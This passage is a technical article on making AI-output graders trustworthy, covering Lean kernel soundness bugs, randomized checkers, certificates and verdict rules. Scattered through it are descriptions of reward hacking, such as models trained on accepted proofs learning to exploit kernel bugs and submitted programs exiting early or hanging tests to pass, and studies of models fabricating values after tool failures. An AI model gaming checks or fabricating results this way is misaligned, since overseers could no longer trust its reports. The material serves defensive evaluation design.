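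Two tools can also share a fault through a common library. Lean and many algebra systems use GMP, a library for arithmetic on whole numbers too large for the processor to handle directly. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), bugs in GMP versions before 6.3.0 can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. Since September 14, 2026, building Lean with an older GMP fails unless the developer overrides the version check.

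### Why a small kernel helps

Most of a proof assistant's code helps people find and write proofs. In Lean, a component called the elaborator runs the tactics and turns the user's text into a fully detailed proof, which the kernel then checks. If the elaborator or a tactic produces an invalid proof, a correct kernel rejects it, so people have to trust only the kernel and what it runs on.

The idea dates from Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s proof assistant. *50 years of proof assistants* explains that LCF's programming language had a special type for theorems, and that only the kernel's rules of inference could create a value of that type.

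A grader loses some of this protection when it gives partial marks. In Kim and Yun's training method, the elaborator produces the reports on individual tactics, and the kernel checks only the finished proof. Marks for the steps before the first error therefore depend on more code being correct than a verdict on the whole proof does.

The check marks in Lean's editor also depend on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that received the blue check marks for a proved theorem. The proof exploited a fault outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up strings. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the first release candidate for 4.34.0.

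A perfect kernel would still depend on Lean's logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares this logic with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, on statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean's logic proves such a statement exactly when ZFC does with the added assumption that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone can't prove they exist. Anyone who trusts ZFC with this assumption can therefore trust Lean's logic for these statements.

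### Kernel bugs found in 2026

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. An attacker usually aims to prove the statement `False`, from which every other statement follows. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's kernel added features for speed, such as built-in arithmetic for large numbers, and these introduced bugs.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. De Moura (2026) explains the fault behind the disproof in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. To check certain data types, the proof-checking kernel first built a simplified version of the definition. This version omitted some parameters, so the kernel never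 checked them, and a proof could include a meaningless expression in one of them without being rejected. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix an hour later.

Lean's release notes list several other soundness bugs from the same summer, some of which are in the table. Comparator is the tool that checks a submitted proof against a fixed statement, and nanoda is an independent kernel written in Rust.

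| Fixed in 2026 | What went wrong | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| July 22, Lean 4.32.1 | The kernel allowed undeclared variables in some definitions | Comparator unaffected |
| July 28, Lean 4.32.2 | The kernel did not check some parameters of data types | Comparator affected; nanoda did not have this bug |
| August 10, Lean 4.33.0 | The kernel did not recognise that some types could be logical statements | Comparator affected; nanoda caught it |
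| September 14, Lean 4.34.0 | The result of comparing two expressions depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda caught it |
| September 14, Lean 4.34.0 | The kernel skipped a check when it could not work out an expression's type | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| September 14, Lean 4.34.0 | A 32-bit counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | Kernels without Lean's runtime unaffected |

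Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last four bugs in the table with AI models. Someone has to construct an input to trigger any of the bugs in the table, usually with a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel, so an ordinary proof would not trigger one by accident. But training that rewards a model for accepted proofs also rewards it for exploiting such a bug. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks and recommends always checking possible attacks with Comparator.

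### What a second kernel adds

The Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version had a different bug, which its developers had just fixed. The proof hid an expression in the place the official kernel never checked, and the bug made the old nanoda accept it. Even if two kernels have unrelated bugs, someone who searches for a proof that passes both may find one, so multiplying the kernels' failure rates greatly underestimates the risk.

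In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that a second, independent checker is worthwhile. He knows of no case in which one caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. A second checker also needs complete proofs, which take a lot of memory to store, and LCF's design avoids storing them.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further kernel mistakes Selsam had found up to then. People had built those test cases to expose bugs, so they are the relevant evidence for a grader that receives proofs from a model trained to get them accepted. They don't show that second checkers catch errors in ordinary mathematics. De Moura also argues that with complete proofs, the kernel can run in a separate process, where a malicious program can't alter it.

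The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, shows that kernels differ in which bad proofs they accept. In Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which uses the comparison bug from September, 12 of 18 kernels rejected the false proof and four accepted it. One of those four, rpylean, rejected the proof in Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which uses the bug behind the Collatz disproof. Kernels that share methods are less useful for checking each other. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported the affected code.

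Researchers can also prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude models wrote in Lean and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but a faulty compiler or runtime could still make it accept a bad proof. Because a bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, the developers also made a Rust version, con-ron, and proved that it follows the same checking method.

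The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so con-leche is not fully independent of that kernel. The proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Since October 2026, one Lean command can recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. But some projects now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method for outside kernels does not scale to that size.

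### Programs that check other programs

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced a way to check an answer by asking the same program more questions. Let f be the function we want and P a program that is supposed to compute it. A program checker for f is an oracle machine C that uses random bits and has P as its oracle. Given an input x and a number k, it must meet two conditions:

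1. If P is right on every input, C returns "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).
2. If P(x) ≠ f(x), C returns "faulty" with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, C may return either answer. Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* states the second condition more loosely, requiring C to flag any incorrect program. A checker that makes few queries can't do that if the program fails only on a single unrelated input. A project summary on Grantome explains that a checker gives a probabilistic guarantee for one input, whereas formal verification covers every input before the program runs.

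Blum and Kannan also require the checker to be faster than any program for f, counting each call to P as one step. Otherwise the checker could ignore P and calculate f on its own, and that calculation might have bugs too.

Their method works well for deciding whether two networks G and H are the same up to relabelling their points. If P returns yes, the checker uses more queries to build the relabelling one point at a time, then compares the links. If P returns no, there is no relabelling to check, so the checker flips a coin to choose G or H, randomly relabels the chosen network, and queries P on the result and G. P should return yes if the checker chose G and no if it chose H.

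If P was right that the networks differ, and makes no mistakes on these queries, it passes every round. If the networks are really the same, a random relabelling of G looks exactly like a random relabelling of H. The query contains no information about the coin, so P gives the expected answer with probability 1/2. If P's "no" was wrong, it therefore passes all 20 rounds with probability 2^(−20), which is less than one in a million. P can't improve these odds by storing earlier queries, because each round uses a new coin flip.

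### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Some answers can be checked without calling the tool again. Suppose a tool multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. Freivalds' test, from the 1970s, picks a random vector r of n zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two are always equal.

If C is wrong, the table D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. The entry of Dr in the same row is d · r_j plus terms that don't depend on r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, the entry can't be zero for both r_j = 0 and r_j = 1, so a random r misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

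For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the tool returns 51 instead of 50.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

With 20 independent vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 1,048,576. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables by the school method takes 1,000³, or one billion, multiplications. Testing one vector takes three products of a table and a vector, or 3 million multiplications. Testing 20 vectors therefore takes 60 million, about one-seventeenth as many as repeating the calculation.

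The arithmetic must be exact, since rounding can make two equal results look different. The vectors must also be random and chosen after the tool has returned C, because anyone who knows them in advance can construct a wrong table that passes. The grader should therefore get them from a random number generator instead of having the network write bits that look random.

### Correcting wrong answers with random queries

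Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that a program with occasional errors can sometimes be used to compute the right answer on every input. The simplest case is a function with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where all numbers are remainders after division by some N.

Suppose f(x) is the remainder when 7x is divided by 1,000, and that P wrongly returns 501 for x = 500. We can avoid asking P about 500 by picking a random r, say 123, and asking about 123 and 500 − 123 = 377 instead. P returns 861 and 639, which add up to 1,500. Dividing that by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 500, which is the correct value of f(500).

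If P is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, this method fails with probability at most 2ε, because each of its two queries is uniformly random by itself, even though they are related. If ε is 1%, one attempt fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority answer from five attempts is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Repeating the original query wouldn't help, because P always returns 501 for 500.

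The method requires P to answer each query the same way whatever came before, so it could fail on a tool with a memory. We must also be able to reconstruct the function's value at one point from its values at random points. We can do this for the permanent when the entries are remainders after division by a large enough prime, because its values at n + 1 random-looking tables along a line determine its value at the table we want. But nobody knows a similar method for most queries a grader sends to a tool, such as whether a student's program meets its specification.

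### Solvers that return certificates

A tool can return evidence for its answer. When a SAT solver finds that a formula is satisfiable, it can return values for the variables, and the grader only has to substitute them into the formula to check the answer. For an unsatisfiable formula, modern solvers can return a proof.

In a resolution proof, each step combines two clauses that disagree about one variable and keeps everything else. Take these four clauses:

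(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b).

The first two clauses give a, and the last two give not a, so no values can satisfy all four. A checker doesn't have to know how the solver found the proof, so any bug in the search that leads to a wrong answer leaves a step that fails the check. The check also catches wrong answers caused by bugs in the software that built the solver. For example, a fault in the GCC compiler once made the solver MiniSat report that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

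These proofs can be extremely long. Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n. Other proof systems have short proofs of this. But if some system had a polynomial-length, quickly checkable proof for every unsatisfiable formula, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every no-instance has a short certificate. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ.

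### Machines that are right with any oracle

Schöning's *Robust algorithms* (1985) defined a stronger kind of protection. An oracle machine is robust if it gives the same verdict on every input whichever oracle it has, so a bad oracle can slow it down but can't make its verdict wrong. An oracle helps a robust machine if the machine runs in polynomial time when using that oracle.

For satisfiability, a robust machine can set the variables one at a time, querying the oracle before each choice about whether the formula still has a solution. It then checks whether the resulting values satisfy the formula. If they do, it accepts, and if not, it tries every possible setting. With a correct SAT solver as its oracle, the machine is fast on satisfiable formulas. It remains slow on unsatisfiable ones because it can't rely on the oracle's answer that no solution exists.

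Ko's *On helping by robust oracle machines* (1987) studies this one-sided help, in which the machine has to be fast only on yes-instances. An oracle in NP can help in this way with exactly the problems in NP. The search above works for any problem in NP. For the other direction, the oracle's answers during a fast run that accepts x form a certificate for x. Someone can check it by rerunning the machine with those answers and confirming that repeated queries get the same answer. No list of answers can make the machine accept a no-instance, because the machine is correct with every oracle.

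Schöning's original version requires the machine to be fast on no-instances too. The same argument then gives certificates for both answers, so the problems covered are exactly those in both NP and coNP. One example is deciding whether a number N has a factor between 2 and m, for a given m < N. The list of N's prime factors is a certificate for either answer, and a polynomial-time program can check that each factor is prime.

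The machine can check more kinds of answers if it has random bits. Arvind, Kobler and Schuler note in *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* that oracles that help robust machines that use random bits correspond to honest provers in interactive proofs. In such a proof, a checker questions a powerful party it doesn't trust, as in the coin-flipping test for networks.

A real grader can rarely complete the exhaustive search that makes these machines robust. A formula with 100 variables, for example, has about 10³⁰ settings to try. The grader can instead return "inconclusive" when the tool's evidence fails the check. A faulty tool may then prevent a verdict, but it can't cause a wrong one if the check is sound.

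### Which checks need a second tool

The base machine could in theory do some of these checks by itself.

| Answer to check | How to check it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfiable", with values | Substitute the values | A single pass |
| "Unsatisfiable", with every resolution step | Compare each step with the two clauses it combines | A single pass |
| Matrix product | Freivalds' test | A single pass and random bits |
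| "Unsatisfiable", with a compressed proof | Work out the missing steps | A chain of thought, or a second program |
| Two networks are different | Random relabelling | More queries to the same tool, and random bits |
| A Lean proof is valid | Run another kernel | A second tool |
| The output of an arbitrary program | Run it in another interpreter | A second tool |

A single pass with blank padding tokens can do the first three because it can check all the clauses or steps in parallel, or add many numbers at once. It could also multiply the matrices itself, since matrix multiplication is in TC0 too, so Freivalds' test saves work but doesn't make any new problem solvable. Common compressed proofs leave out intermediate steps, and recovering them means following chains in which each forced value forces the next. Following these chains is P-complete, so a single pass probably can't do it.

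In practice, a short program rather than the model should do even the easy checks. Three 1,000 × 1,000 tables contain 3 million numbers, and Qwen3-8B couldn't reliably count the Os in a letter. The program for Freivalds' test is only a few lines long, so a person can read all of it. If it runs in the same interpreter as the multiplication, it can catch a faulty multiplication routine, but a fault in the interpreter's basic arithmetic may affect both. To protect against that too, the developer has to run the check in a different language or with a different number library.

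## Reading the tool's answer

Suppose a student's claim is true, the grader translates it faithfully, and Lean finds no proof within ten minutes. If the grader then fails the student, it has treated "no proof found" as "false". The error is in how the grader turned Lean's output into a verdict, not in the translation or in Lean itself.

### Passed, refuted or inconclusive

A grader can avoid this mistake by labeling each tool output "passed" if it establishes that the work meets the requirement, "refuted" if it establishes that the work does not, and "inconclusive" otherwise. FaithSieve sorts the evidence on each step of a proof in the same way.

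| Output | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of the claim | Passed | The claim follows from the axioms |
| Lean accepts a proof of the negation | Refuted | The claim is false |
| The proof search ends without a proof | Inconclusive | A longer search might find one |
| The difference of two expressions simplifies to 0 | Passed | They are equal wherever the simplification is valid |
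| The difference does not simplify to 0 | Inconclusive | The system may lack a rule, and no system can decide every case |
| The difference is 3 at x = 2 | Refuted | One value is enough to show that they differ |
| A correct test fails | Refuted | The program is wrong on that input |
| The grader's own checking program crashes or times out | Inconclusive | The check never finished |

If the student's program times out, the value depends on the requirement. A program that had to finish within two seconds and was still running has failed, but if the task set no time limit, the timeout is inconclusive. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), in which models judge contest programs, distinguishes these cases. Its possible verdicts are accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, runtime error and compile error.

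A grader that runs several checks also needs a rule for combining their results. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) classifies the checks that AI agents run on their own work, using a rule in which any clear evidence of an error outweighs all the passes and, if there is none, any clear evidence of success counts as support. This rule describes what an agent has found, but it would be too generous for grading. If a program passes its tests but the check for forbidden loops crashes, the rule still counts the tests as support, even though nobody knows whether the program contains a loop. When work has to meet every requirement, the combined result should be "passed" only if every check passed.

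### What to do with an inconclusive result

After an inconclusive result, a grader can retry with more time, call another tool, let the network judge from the text, or abstain. Suppose it receives 60 true claims and 40 false ones. A tool that makes no mistakes proves 45 of the true claims and disproves 25 of the false ones, leaving 15 true and 15 false claims unresolved.

| Treatment of the remaining 30 | False accept rate | False reject rate | Still undecided |
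|---|---|---|---|
| Fail them all | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| Pass them all | 37.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Text judgment that is right 80% of the time | 7.5% | 5% | 0 |
| Retry, which proves 6 more true claims | 0% | 0% | 24 |
| Search for counterexamples, which finds 12 | 0% | 0% | 18 |
| Abstain | 0% | 0% | 30 |

The 80% is probably optimistic, because the claims a tool leaves undecided tend to be the hard ones. A grader that passes undecided work also creates an incentive to produce it, since a program that makes the tests hang would pass.

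Abstaining avoids both kinds of error but leaves the grading to someone else, so developers should count missing verdicts separately from wrong ones. A grader with few missing verdicts can still be inaccurate. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for AI agents' tasks. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the system left only 7 candidates without a verdict but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

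Language models also abstain less often than their instructions require. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave language model judges factual claims along with the evidence for and against them. The judges could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four recent models chose "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of the time, even though the prompt described "conflicting" in detail and gave three examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, the range was 59% to 64%. When Xu asked two of the judges afresh whether the evidence was mixed, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. These judges had no tools, but a grader that reads an inconclusive tool output may have the same tendency.

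### How JURY-RL rewards unproved answers

Inconclusive results matter even more in training, where the model learns from every reward. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate the problem and the candidate into Lean, check the translation, and try up to 16 times to prove the result. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

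If no proof appears, the candidate may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. The system never tries to prove that a candidate is wrong, so it cannot tell these cases apart and treats them all as inconclusive.

The training method compares each solution's reward with the average of the eight, so a problem on which all eight earn the same reward teaches the model nothing. Rewarding the most common answer anyway would reinforce popular mistakes. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback called ResZero. Let α be the share of solutions that give the most common answer, and c a small constant. Each of those solutions earns

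−cα + cα².

For any other solution i, let z_i be the share of the remaining minority solutions that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of these shares. Solution i earns

α(z_i − z̄) + cα².

The eight rewards always add up to zero. In the paper's example, four solutions give the most common answer, three give an answer b, and one gives a different answer, so α is 0.5. Each b solution agrees with two of the other three minority solutions, so its z is 2/3. The lone solution's z is 0, and the average z is 0.5. With c = 0.1, each solution with the most common answer gets −0.025, each b solution gets about 0.108, and the lone solution gets −0.225.

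The reward for b is positive even though no tool has checked b. The lone answer's penalty is nine times as large as the most common answer's. At c = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, it is 99 times as large. ResZero therefore keeps the model trying alternatives but provides no evidence about which answer is right. If the most common answer was correct and the search merely failed, the reward pushes the model away from the correct answer.

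The researchers compared ResZero with three other fallbacks. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks after training.

| Reward when there is no proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Zero for every solution | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Reward for a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Reward for the most common answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

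Giving every solution zero, which is like abstaining, came second for all three models. The worst choice for both Qwen models was rewarding the most common answer, which is like relying on the network's own judgment. Relying on that judgment would do less harm to a single verdict than in training, where each mistake makes the next one more likely.

The paper also measures the effect of retries. With one attempt, the Lean pipeline accepted about 30% of the correct answers, and with 16 it accepted nearly 90%. In both cases, about 85% of the answers it accepted were correct. So for every 100 correct answers it grades, the number of wrong answers it accepts rises from about 5 to about 16. Retries prevent many false rejects, but they also give the prover more chances to prove a mistranslated statement. Chen and colleagues attribute the wrong acceptances mainly to translation and the check on it.

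Further attempts helped less. On the 500 problems of MATH500, increasing the limit from 16 attempts to 64 raised the share of answers proved from 87.6% to 91.1% and doubled the running time.

### "Found 20 document(s)"

An output can also mislead by leaving something out. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a digitized archive of 17,807 documents, used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920. The search tool fetched at most 20 of them, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that saw only this text could not know about the other 4,752.

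Jeffries calls the code that turns a tool's internal result into text the formatter, and found four kinds of fault in it:

- **Search limits.** A tool read only the first million characters of a document but reported that it had searched the full text.
- **Cut-off lists.** The 20 documents from 1920 are an example.
- **Estimates.** A tool estimated a page number from the position of a word and printed it as if it were exact.
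- **Identifiers.** Documents and page scans had separate numberings, and the output did not label them. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items, so looking up the wrong kind of number returned a real but irrelevant page.

For the experiment, Jeffries built 40 cases, ten for each fault. Each case had one tool result, worded once incompletely and once completely. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered each question five times under each wording, for a total of 1,200 runs. Jeffries used eight cases to refine the grading rules, so the main results for agents come from the other 32. Two models graded every answer against a list of forbidden claims fixed in advance. They agreed on 96% of the answers, and a person settled the rest.

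To test verifiers, Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case, for example, that the archive has exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three models then judged whether the tool's output supported that answer, once with each wording.

| What the incomplete wording left out | Agents' answers with a forbidden claim (incomplete wording) | The same (complete wording) | Verifiers accepting the false answer (incomplete wording) | The same (complete wording) |
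|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search limits | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That the list was cut off | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a value was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The type of an identifier | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three faults, verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times under the incomplete wording and never under the complete one. The wording caused the change, since nothing else differed.

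Labelling the identifiers barely helped when the user asked for a scan number and the output contained only a document number. Under the complete wording, only 7 of 120 answers correctly said that the output gave no scan number. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference between the two, for example by rejecting a document number wherever it expects a scan number.

In another test, Jeffries gave verifiers 46 false answers that agents had written about search limits and cut-off lists, and varied both the evidence and the question.

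| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

The verifiers rejected all 46 answers only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answers were correct. A verifier asked whether the output supports an answer may reasonably ignore facts from outside that output. A grader's instructions therefore have to match the kind of verdict its developer wants.

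All the cases come from one system, and Jeffries chose them for their known faults, so the figures don't show how often such faults occur. The agents saw a single output and could not call the tool again. The complete wording also added instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent, while one incomplete version explicitly allowed this. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole rewording, not of the missing facts alone. An audit using a short prompt found a similar fault in each of two other systems, the popular open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

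### Overruling a correct output

A network can also receive a correct and complete output and still give a different answer. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve mathematics problems with an interpreter. One problem asks for the smallest squared distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is u²/4 − 8u + 81, which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The interpreter returned 17, but the model followed its own reasoning and answered 18. Cases like this made up at least 15% of the wrong answers for every combination of four models and four problem sets. Another language model classified the errors, so the shares are approximate.

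Graders do this too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers falsely told the judges in the prompt that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the work anyway.

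For the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of these reversals came after the judge had investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion. Both judges also changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated longer, so telling them to check more would probably not help. For one of them, a single instruction not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share of overturned verdicts from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Where possible, developers should keep earlier opinions out of the grader's input.

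Telling the network to always believe the tool would cause the opposite error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), researchers secretly changed the numbers an interpreter returned to 14 models. On arithmetic problems they could solve without a tool, the models gave the false number 33.5% of the time on average.

### Verdict rules in ordinary code

An ordinary program can make many of these decisions without a network by applying a fixed rule to the output, provided the output clearly shows what happened.

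*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a clear status helps. The researchers had tools return unusable data and checked whether models reported the failure honestly. With a typical system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash always reported it honestly when the output contained the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, the model invented a value, passed on the useless one or gave a false excuse in 45.3% of cases. Across all types of failure, it did one of these in 14.1% of cases. That rate fell to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to write a line with "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. A program can also read that line. Sethi and colleagues also suggest having software detect unusable data and mark it as an error before the model sees it, but they have not tested this.

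Most tools return an exit code, a number that shows how a run ended, but its meaning varies by tool. The Python test runner pytest returns 0 if all tests pass, 1 if some fail and 5 if it finds no tests. Many SAT solvers return 10 for "satisfiable" and 20 for "unsatisfiable", so a script that treats every nonzero code as an error would discard both answers. Lean returns 0 for a file whose proof contains the placeholder "sorry", because the placeholder triggers only a warning. A submitted program can end a test run early with code 0 if it runs in the same process as the tests. The rule should therefore also require a report that lists the expected number of passed tests.

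For the student's function that adds up squares, the checking program could return a record of how many inputs it was meant to try, how many it tried, and any counterexample. The verdict then takes three lines:

```
if counterexample is not None: verdict = "refuted"
elif checked == planned:       verdict = "passed"
else:                          verdict = "inconclusive"
```

A run that stopped early can still provide a valid counterexample, but it must cover the full range to count as a pass. A similar rule could have caught the cut-off list if "Found 20 document(s)" had come with the fields "returned: 20" and "total: 4772".

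Code can also restrict a verdict that the network proposes. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a model judges a claim and rates each passage of evidence. A program accepts "supported" only if the model rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and reported that the evidence covers the whole claim. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This catches verdicts that contradict the model's ratings, but not wrong verdicts that match ratings based on a misread passage.

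Fixed rules work best on structured data. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compares how a fixed-rule program and two language models checked 97 test runs of voice agents. Each model agreed with the program in 96 runs on whether the agent had made exactly the right changes in the right order. When the evidence was speech, the program made mistakes such as misreading spoken postal codes. The models also made mistakes, including a verdict that was inconsistent with the evidence the model had quoted.

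A fixed rule can't correct for a faulty test, so developers can let the network flag a test that seems to contradict the requirement and send the work to a person. The person then reviews correct work that failed a bad test. Because the network can't change the verdict, a false note in the prompt can't turn a failed test into a pass.

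## Adding up the errors and finding their source

A grader can pass wrong work because it never called the tool, because its query no longer matched what it was meant to check, because the tool was wrong, or because it misread the tool's answer. Developers who know how often each of these happens can calculate the grader's overall error rate and see which stage to improve first.

### One formula for each kind of error

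This example covers only work that doesn't meet the requirement, and every query is about whether the work is right. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning, for wrong work | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of the work that the grader sends to the tool | 95% |
| b | False accept rate when the grader judges from the text alone | 30% |
| d | Chance that the query has drifted to a true statement | 8% |
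| t | Chance that the tool answers a query wrongly | 0.1% |
| m | Chance that the grader takes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes | 2% |

The tool returns yes if drift has made the query true and the tool answers correctly, or if the query is still false and the tool answers wrongly. The chance of a yes is therefore

q = d(1 − t) + (1 − d)t,

which is 8.1% here. The grader passes the work if it reads a yes correctly or misreads a no. Adding the work that it judges from the text gives

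false accept rate = (1 − r)b + r[q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m].

The text-only part contributes 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, and the part with the tool contributes 9.3%, for a total false-accept rate of 10.8%. A perfect tool would lower the total only to 10.7%, so a second proof kernel would be almost useless for this grader. A better translator that halved the drift would lower the total to 7.1%, preventing about a third of the false accepts.

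For false rejects, take only correct work. Let r′ and b′ be the share sent to the tool and the text-only false reject rate, and let d′ be the chance that the query has drifted to a false statement. Tools often fail to establish true statements, for instance when a proof search runs out of time, so let u be the chance of that. If the grader fails all work without a yes, and we ignore the tiny chance that the tool confirms a false query, then

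s = (1 − d′)(1 − u)

false reject rate = (1 − r′)b′ + r′[(1 − s)(1 − m) + sm],

where s is the chance of a yes. With invented values of 95% for r′, 10% for b′, 2% for d′, 10% for u and 2% for m, the rate is 13.2%. Halving the drift lowers it to 12.3%, and halving the tool's failures lowers it to 8.7%. So the tool matters much more for false rejects than for false accepts.

If the grader instead judged undecided work from the text, the false reject rate would fall to 5.0%. But if the tool also left a tenth of its queries about wrong work undecided, the false accept rate would rise by about 2.7 percentage points.

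Both formulas assume one query per verdict, but small error rates add up when work has many steps. In the linear algebra course, Guo and colleagues found that the system rejected 40 of 1,020 correct, faithfully translated steps, or 4%. The proofs averaged about eight steps. If the errors were independent, 28% of correct eight-step proofs (1 − 0.96⁸) would contain at least one rejected step. The system reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs, or 20%. The errors may cluster in certain proofs, but with only 56 proofs the difference could also be chance.

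### Where the formulas fail

The drift rate d in the first formula has to come from wrong work, where the system in the same course drifted most. That system's drift rate was 3.5% for all steps and 18.8% for incorrect steps. With the other invented values unchanged, these rates give false accept rates of 6.7% and 20.6%. The 20.6% is an upper estimate, because some unfaithful translations of wrong steps may still have been false. The 19% that Mohammad and Sheikh report can't be used for d either, because it covers all the statements in their sample.

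Similarly, b has to be estimated from the work that the grader doesn't send to the tool. If the grader tends not to send the vaguest claims, its text-only error rate on average work will underestimate b.

The formulas also multiply the rates as if errors at different stages were unrelated. Suppose the grader still misreads 2% of answers, but only when the answer is "yes". On wrong work, every misreading then prevents a false accept, so the false-accept rate falls to 7.3%. If the grader misreads only "no" answers, the rate is 11.1%. The average error rates for each stage therefore don't determine the total, and developers should also measure the total directly.

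### Why a vote may not help

Translating each claim three times and taking the majority verdict reduces only the drift that varies from one translation to the next. If each translation drifts independently with probability 8%, at least two of the three drift only 1.8% of the time. But if the translator always repairs the same missing transpose, all three translations contain that repair and the rate stays at 8%. If half of the drift is repeatable in this way, the vote lowers the rate to about 4.5%.

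Models repeat their mistakes. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan workflows by majority vote. Of 25 tasks on which a wrong plan had won Qwen3.5-9B's vote, the same wrong plan won again on 24 in an independent run. Changing how the model generates candidate plans can help. When GPT-4o-mini used a different procedure, only 5 of 22 wrong plans won again.

A vote also can't choose a good translation when none of the candidates is good. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) turned English requirements, such as one about encrypting data in transit, into formal rules. On the 152 requirements where the candidate translations differed, the majority choice was strong enough 76% of the time. For 10 of the 152, none of the candidates was strong enough.

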